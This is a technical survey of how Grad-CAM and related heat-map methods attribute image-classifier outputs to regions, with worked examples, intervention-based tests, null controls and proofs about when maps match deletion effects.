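# Causal validity of Grad-CAM and related heat maps for image classifiers

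## Heat maps, interventions and null controls

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph or scan and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. An attribution map is a grid of scores, drawn as a heat map over the image, that is meant to show how much each region mattered to the classifier's output. Engineers, doctors and researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier reaches its answers for good reasons. The best-known method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which has many variants.

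Suppose a classifier gives "dog" its highest score for a photograph of a dog lying on a lawn, and the brightest part of the Grad-CAM map covers the dog's head. The map may be bright there because the score depends on the head. But heads also have a lot of sharp contrast and tend to be near the middle of the frame, and some methods favour the same spot in every image. Most people would choose the first explanation and conclude that the classifier recognised the dog by its head. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses nearly the same case, a map that highlights a cat's ears, and warns that a vivid picture gives a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. We can separate the explanations by changing something and running the classifier again, but not by inspecting the map alone.

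### From photograph to score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, usually on a coarser grid. In the sign-language classifier of *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the stage used to compute the heat maps has a 14 by 14 grid, and each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels. A heat map at that resolution can show where a hand is but not the outline of a finger.

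The last layers turn the feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the "dog" logit with respect to a value inside the network is the rate at which the logit would change if that value changed very slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each feature map before adding the maps together. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, point out that gradients measure local sensitivity, which need not match causal contribution. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing the dog's head from the picture. The gradient can even be close to zero for a feature the score depends on heavily, when the score has levelled off.

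Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers (a token), and mix the tokens through attention, an operation that lets any patch influence any other. By the later layers, the token at the dog's position may carry information from anywhere in the image. A method designed for feature maps therefore needs a substitute, such as patch tokens or attention weights, and the choice affects the heat map.

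### Looking right, landing on the object, and mattering

People may take the map of the dog to show that the explanation is convincing, that the method has found the dog, or that the score depends on the dog's head. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Plausibility is how convincing a map looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. They were writing about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model works. Such an explanation may be worse than none. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since anyone who could recognise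 a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model.

Location means whether the map's bright area falls on the object, which researchers measure against boxes or outlines drawn by people. The pointing game, for instance, checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the outline. The classifier's evidence may lie outside the object, however. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes how, when a classifier uses context, a map can fall on the object without being faithful, and a faithful map can miss the object.

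Causal validity is the property that changing the regions a map ranks highly changes the output more than changing other regions of equal area. Write f(x) for the "dog" logit on photograph x, and let

D(R) = f(x) − f(x with region R replaced).

A map has causal validity for a classifier if, on average over many images, D is larger for the regions the map ranks highest than for equally large regions chosen without using the classifier. Causal validity is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend graded measures for faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies the model and someone looking for a counterexample can always find one. Many papers call causal validity "faithfulness", but the term also has stricter meanings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires a faithful map to identify every region that substantially influences the output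 and no others.

A heat map's location accuracy may not match its causal validity when the classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that happens to go with a class in the training data. Suppose nearly every dog in the training photographs was on grass, and the classifier learned to identify dogs from the grass. The map could still peak on the dog's head and pass a location test, even though replacing the head with more grass would not change the score and replacing the grass with carpet would lower it.

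A real medical imaging dataset has this kind of problem. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports that tumours could be classified with high accuracy "even with no information regarding the tumour itself". The suspected cause is how radiologists chose which slices of each scan to include. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used the same data, 3,064 slices from 233 patients, to compare ordinary training with a method that rewards a network when its Grad-CAM maps move with the image under flips and crops. With the reward, the map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, compared with 27% without it. Three tests that removed or restored image regions in the order the map ranked them showed no consistent gain. The rewarded network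 scored better on one, the ordinary network scored better on another, and they tied on the third. The maps therefore moved towards the tumour without clear evidence that the classifier relied on it more. The comparison covers one network design and one random seed, and it does not establish that either network ignores the tumour.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose scores could not depend on the bottom 24% of the image. They did this by permanently setting to zero the connections from the lower part of its last feature maps. The network still had the correct class among its top five answers 87% of the time. They then made images with one animal in the usable part and a second animal of the same class in the bottom strip. Grad-CAM placed about 22% of the map's strength in that strip. A location test would count brightness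 on the second animal as correct, even though changing that animal could not affect the score.

### Where to intervene

An intervention is a deliberate change to the image or the network, made to see how the output responds. The most common kind is to blur or paint over a region of the image and rerun the classifier. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, fills a lesion with the surrounding tissue, records the fall in the score, and subtracts the average fall from patching up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The subtraction corrects for the small disturbance that any patching may cause. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends blocking attention to the hidden patches instead of painting over them.

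Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, intervenes on the network's internal features rather than on the photograph. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and weights that map by how far the class score falls. The fall is evidence that the score depends on the feature map as a whole, which is a weaker finding than dependence on the pixels under the map's bright cells. Each cell draws on a wide area of the image, and different parts of one feature map can matter to different degrees. In the experiment with the dead strip, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to disconnect nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to cut off just 24% of the pixels. Ablation-CAM still placed about 21% of its heat map's strength in the strip, even though its weights came from real interventions.

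Changing the network's weights produces a different classifier, so it mainly tests the mapping method. The dead strip, for example, tests the method by creating a region whose true importance is zero. The mammography audit replaces every learned weight with a random one and redraws the maps, so any pattern that remains cannot have come from training.

The last kind changes the content of the scene, such as swapping the dog for a cat on the same lawn. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. On test images with the same imbalance, the networks scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the watermark appeared equally often on both animals, the score fell to 0.79. The drop shows, without a heat map, that the networks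 used the watermark. Content edits can also keep the picture natural, whereas a black square may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Important compared with what?

The claim that a head is important is incomplete unless it specifies what would replace the head. Replacing it with black, a blur, grass or a cat's head may give four different values of D. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a demonstration network that learned to answer "automobile" whenever a white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images without the square, Grad-CAM's peak still landed on that corner 92% of the time. The plain corner matters compared with a white square, since adding the square would push the score towards "automobile", but it probably matters very little compared with a blurred copy of itself. The textbook counts the result in Grad-CAM's favour, as a way of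 detecting shortcuts. That is fair for that purpose, but the map is a poor guide to which visible part of the square-free image produced the answer.

The choice of what replaces part of an image can reverse a comparison between heat-map methods. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested maps for a detector of AI-made photographs. One family of methods did better than a control with one replacement and worse with the other, when the replacements were blur and average colour. The class used for comparison also matters. Fur helps to distinguish a dog from a lorry but not from a wolf, so the Finer-CAM method explains why one class scores higher than a similar one.

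Interventions also differ in whether they remove a region or keep only that region. A region is necessary if the network no longer gives the same answer without it, and sufficient if the network still gives that answer when everything else is removed. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ran both tests on images they made by pasting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, with ten classes each, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

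| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene alone | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object alone on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

For the scene classifier, the scene is both necessary and sufficient, and the object is neither. Often, a feature has only one of the two properties. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, either dog may be sufficient for the answer while neither is necessary, because covering one leaves the other. Yang and Kim therefore object to removal tests, which rest on the assumption that there is a single set of important features, when there may be several. In another of their experiments, dogs appeared in every bamboo-forest training image and in no other scene. Taking the dog out of the test images cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so the forest was enough for most images, but the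 dog was needed for about a fifth.

### Null controls

Removing almost any part of an image can lower the classifier's score, so the size of a drop means little by itself. A real heat map has to produce a larger drop than a null control, which is a map made without using the classifier. Kuturin and colleagues use three null controls: random noise, a blob in the centre of the frame, and a drawing of the image's edges. The blob is the most familiar example of a constant control, a useful type that applies the same map to every image.

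The random control accounts for the damage that deleting pixels does regardless of their location. Grad-CAM did better than this control on the sign-language classifier, where deleting pixels in the map's order left an average class probability of 0.081 over the course of the deletion, compared with 0.211 for a random order (lower is better). But random deletion is a weak control, because scattered gaps can leave a hand recognisable when one compact hole would hide it. The centre control is harder to outperform when the subject is usually in the middle of the photograph.

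Edges can also make heat maps misleading. Clark and colleagues examined five attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, and found that pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark had been informative in training. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether it had been informative explained 2% or 3%. An edge filter that used no network behaved in much the same way. Edges also attract the human eye, as Leavitt and Morcos observe, so a map that only traces them will tend to look right. The mammography audit adapts the edge-filter control to its subject by marking small spots that stand out from the surrounding tissue.

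Results from factory inspection support using a constant map as a control. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM maps for a network that classified wafer defects had a blob at the lower right or lower left for most classes, whatever the shape of the defect. A second network of equal accuracy had its bright region elsewhere, and the two networks' maps rarely agreed even on the quadrant. One fixed blob per network would have given nearly as much information about any particular wafer.

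If a map and a null control score equally well, the map's score can be explained without the classifier, by the layout of the photograph, its contours, or the damage that any deletion does. The score is therefore not evidence that the map carries information about the classifier. For this reason, Kuturin and colleagues accept a map only if the confidence interval for its average per-image advantage over the best control is entirely above zero. They treat this as a minimum, since a map that meets it has passed one test with one kind of replacement.

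A map that fails to beat a control may still contain real information. Kuturin and colleagues tested maps on two versions of their detector. The first classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random control on it. The second reacted to more of the edits, and twelve of seventeen maps beat the control. The mapping methods were the same both times, but the first detector's score barely responded to the edits, so there was little for any map to explain. Too few images, an unsuitable replacement or redundancy can also hide real information. In the photograph of two dogs, a map that correctly marks one dog may do no better than a blob on the lawn, because the other dog keeps the score high.

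## How Grad-CAM and related methods compute a map

Grad-CAM and its variants build their maps from a weighted sum of feature maps. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on these methods and found that most of the methods differ in how they set the weights and which layer they use. In the formulas below, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells in the grid, and f is the logit for the class in question.

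### Class activation maps

The method that Grad-CAM generalises is the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced and presented at a conference in 2016. It applies to networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and a single linear layer turns the means into logits:

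f = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here wₖ is the learned weight that connects feature map k to the class. Since the formula contains nothing but sums and products, we can add up the feature maps first and average over the cells afterwards:

f = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map, and the average of its cells is the logit. If the cell over the dog's head is 30 on a 14 by 14 grid, setting all the feature values in that cell to zero lowers the "dog" logit by 30/196, or about 0.15. The map for a different class uses the same feature maps with different weights. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was bright on the round upper part and the map for "palace" was bright on the flat lower part.

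Many networks of the time did not end this way. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues had to cut off the final layers, add the pooling and the linear layer, and retrain on 1.3 million images. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting map explained the modified network rather than the original.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by replacing the learned weights with gradients. The procedure has five steps.

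1. Run the image through the network once. Keep the logit f for the chosen class and the feature maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Work backwards from the logit to find the gradient at every cell of every feature map: gₖ(i, j) = ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Average each feature map's gradients to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
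5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

In a network with the final layers CAM requires, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every cell, so the averaging in step 3 loses nothing and Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM. In other networks the gradient can vary across a feature map and even change sign, and step 3 discards that variation.

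The ReLU in step 4 keeps only the cells where the weighted sum is positive, meaning they are associated with a higher class score. Selvaraju and colleagues expected negative cells to belong to other classes and found that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object.

The rescaling in step 5 hides how strong the evidence is, because it sets the brightest cell to 1 whether its original value was large or tiny. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" dropped below one in a quadrillion, yet the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They interpret this as robustness to tampering, but it also shows that a clear map for a class does not mean the network gave that class a high score.

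The map also depends on the choice of score. Grad-CAM's definition uses the logit, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found software that uses the probability instead. The probability of "dog" also rises when the "cat" logit falls, so its gradient includes evidence about the other classes. Finer-CAM deliberately includes evidence about another class by replacing f with the difference between the logits of two similar classes.

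Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation modifies the pixel gradient by passing a signal back through a ReLU only if both the signal and the ReLU's input in the forward pass were positive.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps and the logit is a linear function of their values, so the gradients are constant.

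| | Feature map values | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| First map | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] | [[1, −1], [−1, −1]] |
| Second map | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] |

The logit is the sum of each value times its gradient, 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, which is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5 for the first map and 2/4 = 0.5 for the second. The top-left cell therefore gets −0.5 × 4 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the bottom-right cell gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.

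Deleting the top-left cell by setting its feature values to zero lowers the logit from 8 to 4. Deleting the bottom-right cell instead has the same effect. The two cells matter equally, but Grad-CAM marks one at full brightness and leaves the other blank.

The error comes from the three empty cells of the first feature map. Their negative gradients describe what would happen if the feature appeared there. These cells contribute nothing to the logit, yet they supply three of the four gradients being averaged. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, attribute the problem to Grad-CAM being able to scale a whole feature map or flip its sign, but not to weight its cells separately.

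### The "counterfactual" map

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a second map, which they called a counterfactual explanation. It uses the same steps with the sign of the gradient reversed:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ −gₖ(i, j)

The map is supposed to show regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should highlight the dog.

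The counterfactual map is computed from the same photograph and the same gradients as the ordinary map, without removing the dog and running the classifier again. It is therefore only a prediction about what an edit would do, and it can be wrong. Before the ReLU, it is the ordinary map with its sign flipped, so it displays the part that the ordinary map discarded. In the two-by-two example, the reversed weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which give the top-left cell a value of 2 and the bottom-right cell 0. If the map were right, removing the top-left cell would raise the score, but removing it halves the score.

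### Grad-CAM variants

Grad-CAM++ was an attempt to handle images with several objects of the same class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give the example of an 80-cell grid with three features that are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, where every active cell has a gradient of 1 and every other cell a gradient of 0. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller features fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient:

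wₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) · ReLU(gₖ(i, j)), where cₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i, j) · Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the sum of the values in feature map k. The coefficient is Lerma and Lucas's simplification of the version that most software uses. They criticize Chattopadhyay and colleagues' derivation of the coefficient. The starting equation has infinitely many solutions because it has many unknown coefficients and only one constraint per class, and the derivation treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature values.

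They also found that the coefficients make little difference in practice. The second term in the denominator is usually small compared with 2, so nearly every coefficient is close to one half. For one photograph in VGG16, a common network, the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, apart from outliers. A run on 10,000 images gave similar results, with rare extreme values where the denominator came close to zero, including one below minus one million. If the coefficients are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

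Lerma and Lucas report that some software called Grad-CAM already removes negative gradients, so two studies that both report using Grad-CAM may be testing different methods. In the two-by-two example, removing negative gradients changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.5, and both active cells then get the value 1. This does not solve the underlying problem, because a positive gradient in an empty cell still raises a feature map's weight.

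XGrad-CAM deals with the empty cells directly. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, replace the plain average with one that weights each gradient by the feature's value at that cell:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ (Aₖ(i, j) / Sₖ) · gₖ(i, j)

Two other variants do without a single weight per feature map. In LayerCAM, each cell's own positive gradient multiplies its feature value:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j))

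Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed it to give usable maps at earlier layers, where the grid is finer, and to combine them with the coarse map from the last layer. HiResCAM keeps the negative gradients as well:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j))

All three methods give each active cell in the example a value of 4, which is how much the logit falls when that cell is deleted. They agree only because each feature map has a single active cell. In a second example, one feature map has the value 1 in both top cells, with gradients of 3 on the left and −1 on the right. The logit is 2. Deleting the left cell lowers it by 3, and deleting the right cell raises it by 1. HiResCAM matches these effects, giving 3 and −1 before the ReLU. XGrad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of 1, so it marks the two cells as equally important.

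LayerCAM handles that case correctly when applied after the ReLU, but it gives the wrong value when features in the same cell have opposite effects on the logit. If one feature adds 4 to the logit and another subtracts 3, deleting the cell lowers the logit by 1. HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 1, but LayerCAM gives it 4.

HiResCAM matches deletion in these cases because the score is linear in the feature values, and Draelos and Carin prove that it works for any network that ends in one linear layer after the last feature maps. They also found that Grad-CAM's bright areas were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's on ordinary photographs. The extra area is a by-product of averaging, but a viewer could mistake it for better coverage of the object.

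### Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM set their weights by intervention instead of gradients. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, use the relative drop in the logit, where f₋ₖ is the logit with feature map k set to zero:

wₖ = (f − f₋ₖ) / f

In the two-by-two example, removing either feature map lowers the logit from 8 to 4, so both Ablation-CAM weights are 0.5. Multiplying these weights by the feature values gives 2 for the top-left cell and 1 for the bottom-right, even though the cells matter equally. This happens because a large feature value affects the map twice, once through the drop in the logit and again through the multiplication. Dividing each drop by Sₖ instead of f would correct this, and in this example it would give exactly XGrad-CAM's weights.

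Score-CAM intervenes on the photograph, using the feature maps as masks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it, so that only the regions where the feature is active stay visible. The weight comes from the score for the masked image minus the score for a baseline image:

wₖ = f(x ⊙ Hₖ) − f(x_b)

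Here Hₖ is the mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and x_b is the baseline, such as a black image. Score-CAM measures how much one region of the image raises the class score above the baseline's score, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. Ablation-CAM is closer to a test of necessity because it measures how much the class score drops when a feature is removed.

Wang and colleagues use class probabilities rather than logits for the weights. In their example of a dog and a cat, the logit version of the "cat" map highlighted both animals, while the probability version separated them. They also used masking to check Grad-CAM's own weights, comparing three feature maps for one photograph. The map over an animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021), but the score rose least when only that map's region stayed visible. This single example shows that gradient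 weights can be misleading but doesn't establish how often this happens.

Both methods are slower than Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass. Fu and colleagues point out that Ablation-CAM needs hundreds of forward passes per image.

*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes the principal components of the feature maps and displays the first one, the pattern that accounts for the most activity across the layer. It uses neither gradients nor scores, so the map is the same for every class. The map often highlights the main object because that object tends to produce the most activity. In the two-by-two example, the first feature map has the larger values, so the first component (without subtracting the mean) is that map, and the bottom-right cell is zero. Eigen-CAM depends on the network's learned features, so it is not quite a null control, but its map contains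 no information about how the network uses those features to reach a particular answer.

The table shows the values each method gives the two active cells, before rescaling. The other two cells are zero throughout. Score-CAM is missing because it needs an actual photograph to mask.

| Method | Weights of the two feature maps | Top-left | Bottom-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the cell is deleted | | 4 | 4 |
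| Grad-CAM | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Counterfactual" Grad-CAM | 0.5, −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 0.25, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| LayerCAM | separate for each cell | 4 | 4 |
| HiResCAM | separate for each cell | 4 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |

### Methods that score pixels

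Another family of methods scores pixels directly instead of using the feature maps. The simplest takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂x, and displays its size, usually the largest value among the three colour channels. These plain gradients are quick to compute but tend to look like noise. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. HiResCAM does the same with feature values in place of pixels.

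SmoothGrad reduces noise in gradient maps by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the gradients computed for each copy. Other methods use the same approach. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes Smooth Grad-CAM++ as averaging Grad-CAM++ maps over noisy copies of the image.

Integrated Gradients deals with scores that have levelled off. It follows a straight path from a baseline image x′, often black, to the real image x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

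IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Suppose the score equals a single input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 3 the plain gradient is zero, although setting x to zero would remove the whole score. Along the path from a baseline of zero to x = 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so Integrated Gradients gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full effect. *IS-CAM* (2020) states the underlying requirement that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

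With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a dog's black nose gets no credit however much the classifier depends on it. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Integrated Grad-CAM* that Grad-CAM's average gradients underestimate how much features contribute, so they integrate Grad-CAM's gradient terms along the same kind of path.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion and RISE need no access to the network's internals, which makes them useful comparators for the CAM methods. Occlusion covers a small patch of the image with a grey square, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the image. The map shows the fall at each position. Each value comes from a real intervention, but it applies only to that patch size and shade of grey.

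Selvaraju and colleagues judged the faithfulness of a map by comparing it with an occlusion map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps averaged 0.254, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. That was higher than for guided backpropagation (0.168) or CAM (0.208), but it is weak agreement between two maps that are supposed to show the same thing.

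RISE covers many regions at once. It generates thousands of random masks on a coarse grid, enlarges them, and runs the classifier on the image under each mask. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

RISE(p) = Σₙ f(x ⊙ Hₙ) · Hₙ(p) / Σₙ Hₙ(p)

Here Hₙ(p) is close to 1 if mask n leaves pixel p visible and close to 0 if the mask hides it. Since each mask hides several regions together, RISE can detect combinations that a single moving square would miss, such as two dogs that can each support the answer alone. However, RISE needs thousands of runs per image, and some random variation remains in the map.

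### Using CAM methods on a vision transformer

Applying a CAM method to a vision transformer usually requires building substitute feature maps from the patch tokens. A common design has 196 patch tokens for a 224 by 224 image, each a list of several hundred numbers. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the classifier computes its output from that token. To build the maps, one sets the class token aside, arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and treats each position in the lists as one channel.

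The choice of layer can determine whether Grad-CAM produces a usable map. At the output of the last block, the logit depends only on the class token, so the gradients for the patch tokens are exactly zero and the map is blank. Grad-CAM therefore has to use tokens from before the last attention step. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) takes tokens from the start of the final block for its own method, and always keeps the class token in place while removing patches.

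Patch tokens cause another difficulty because their values can be negative. Convolutional feature maps usually come out of a ReLU and contain no negative values, so a positive gradient at an active cell means that the feature supports the class. In a patch token, a positive gradient multiplied by a negative value lowers the score, so LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which keep only positive gradients, can keep the wrong ones. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a channel's values, which may be close to zero when positive and negative values cancel.

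A person adapting these methods must also decide whether to use attention. Eshghi and colleagues list several options, including the attention weights themselves and the attention between the class token and each patch. The best-known comparator of this kind is attention rollout. For each layer it averages the attention matrices of the parallel attention heads, then averages the result with the identity matrix, to allow for the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives an estimate of how much of each patch reaches the class token:

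R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â = (A + I)/2

In this formula, A is a layer's average attention matrix, I is the identity matrix, and L is the number of layers. The map is the class token's row of R, arranged as a grid. Like Eigen-CAM, attention rollout never uses the logit, so for a given image it gives the same map for every class.

### Recent designs

Work in 2026 has explored both interventions and more elaborate gradient formulas. DD-CAM uses interventions. Khadka and colleagues argue that existing CAM methods clutter the heat map by including every feature map, so they look for a small set that is enough to keep the network's answer. Their search procedure, borrowed from software debugging, splits the feature maps into groups, sets one group to zero, and discards that group if the top-ranked class stays the same. It then splits the remaining feature maps into smaller groups and repeats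 the test until removing any one of them would change the answer. DD-CAM weights each remaining feature map by how far the logit falls without it. On transformers, the procedure removes patches instead of feature maps, so it tests locations more directly.

The resulting set is sufficient, but it need not be the smallest or the only sufficient set. Suppose that in the two-by-two example a rival class always has a logit of 3. Setting the first feature map to zero leaves a logit of 4, which is still higher than the rival's, so the search discards that feature map. Setting the second to zero as well would leave 0, so the search keeps it. The final map shows only the bottom-right cell. If the search had tested the feature maps in the opposite order, the final map would have shown only the top-left cell. A blank region in a DD-CAM map may therefore also be sufficient for the prediction.

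ADAPT-CAM refines the gradients instead. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, add up the squares of a feature map's gradients, so that positive and negative values cannot cancel. In the two-by-two example both feature maps would get the same total, 4, where Grad-CAM's averages had opposite signs. The method then reduces the weight of feature maps whose gradients change quickly around the current values, since a gradient is a poor guide to larger changes there:

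αₖ ≈ (1 + λ · Qₖ/Eₖ)⁻ᵖ

Eₖ is the sum of squared gradients, and Qₖ measures how quickly the gradients change, weighted by the feature values. The method estimates λ and p separately for each image. It multiplies the result by each cell's positive gradient and by a version of the feature map with enhanced local contrast, then reduces the influence of the feature maps that contribute least. For a linear score, where the gradients do not change, every αₖ is about 1 and the core of the formula is close to LayerCAM. The extra term requires one more backward run, and the weights still come entirely from gradients on the unedited image.

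## Mathematical results on what the maps can guarantee

For some networks, a map made from one unedited image gives the exact effect of deleting part of the feature maps. Whether it does depends on the head, meaning the layers between the chosen feature maps and the logit. The guarantee applies to cells of the feature maps, which are not the same as patches of the photograph.

### When a map divides the logit exactly

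If the head consists of average pooling and one linear layer, the logit is the average of the Z cells of the class activation map M, plus the bias b, a constant that the layer adds for every image:

f = b + Σᵢⱼ M(i, j)/Z

Setting several cells to zero lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, but Draelos and Carin point out that this was unnecessary, because a constant has no gradient and so doesn't affect the map. The widely used ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families have this kind of head. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer.

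The displayed heat map no longer has this property. Suppose three cells contribute 5, 3 and −6 to a logit of 2. After the ReLU and the rescaling, they appear as 1, 0.6 and 0, so the cell with the largest effect is blank.

A map that divides one class's logit among cells can also highlight cells that don't affect the choice between classes. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) shows that with two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A cell that adds 2 to both the "dog" and "wolf" logits is bright on the "dog" map, but deleting it does not change the choice between them. For a linear head, subtracting one class's map from the other's before the ReLU gives each cell's exact contribution to the logit difference.

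Other networks have a linear layer with a separate weight for every location, wₖ(i, j), instead of pooling first:

f = b + Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient of f with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(i, j). HiResCAM therefore reproduces the terms that the network adds up to get the logit, which is the core of Draelos and Carin's proof. They compare this to linear regression, where a variable's coefficient times its value gives its share of the prediction.

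Grad-CAM replaces wₖ(i, j) with its average over the grid, w̄ₖ. Before the ReLU, the resulting error at a cell is

Σₖ (w̄ₖ − wₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)

The error is zero if each feature map has the same weight at every position, which average pooling ensures. Otherwise, Grad-CAM does not account for how a feature's effect on the logit varies by position. In the two-by-two example, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to −1, although the logit is 8.

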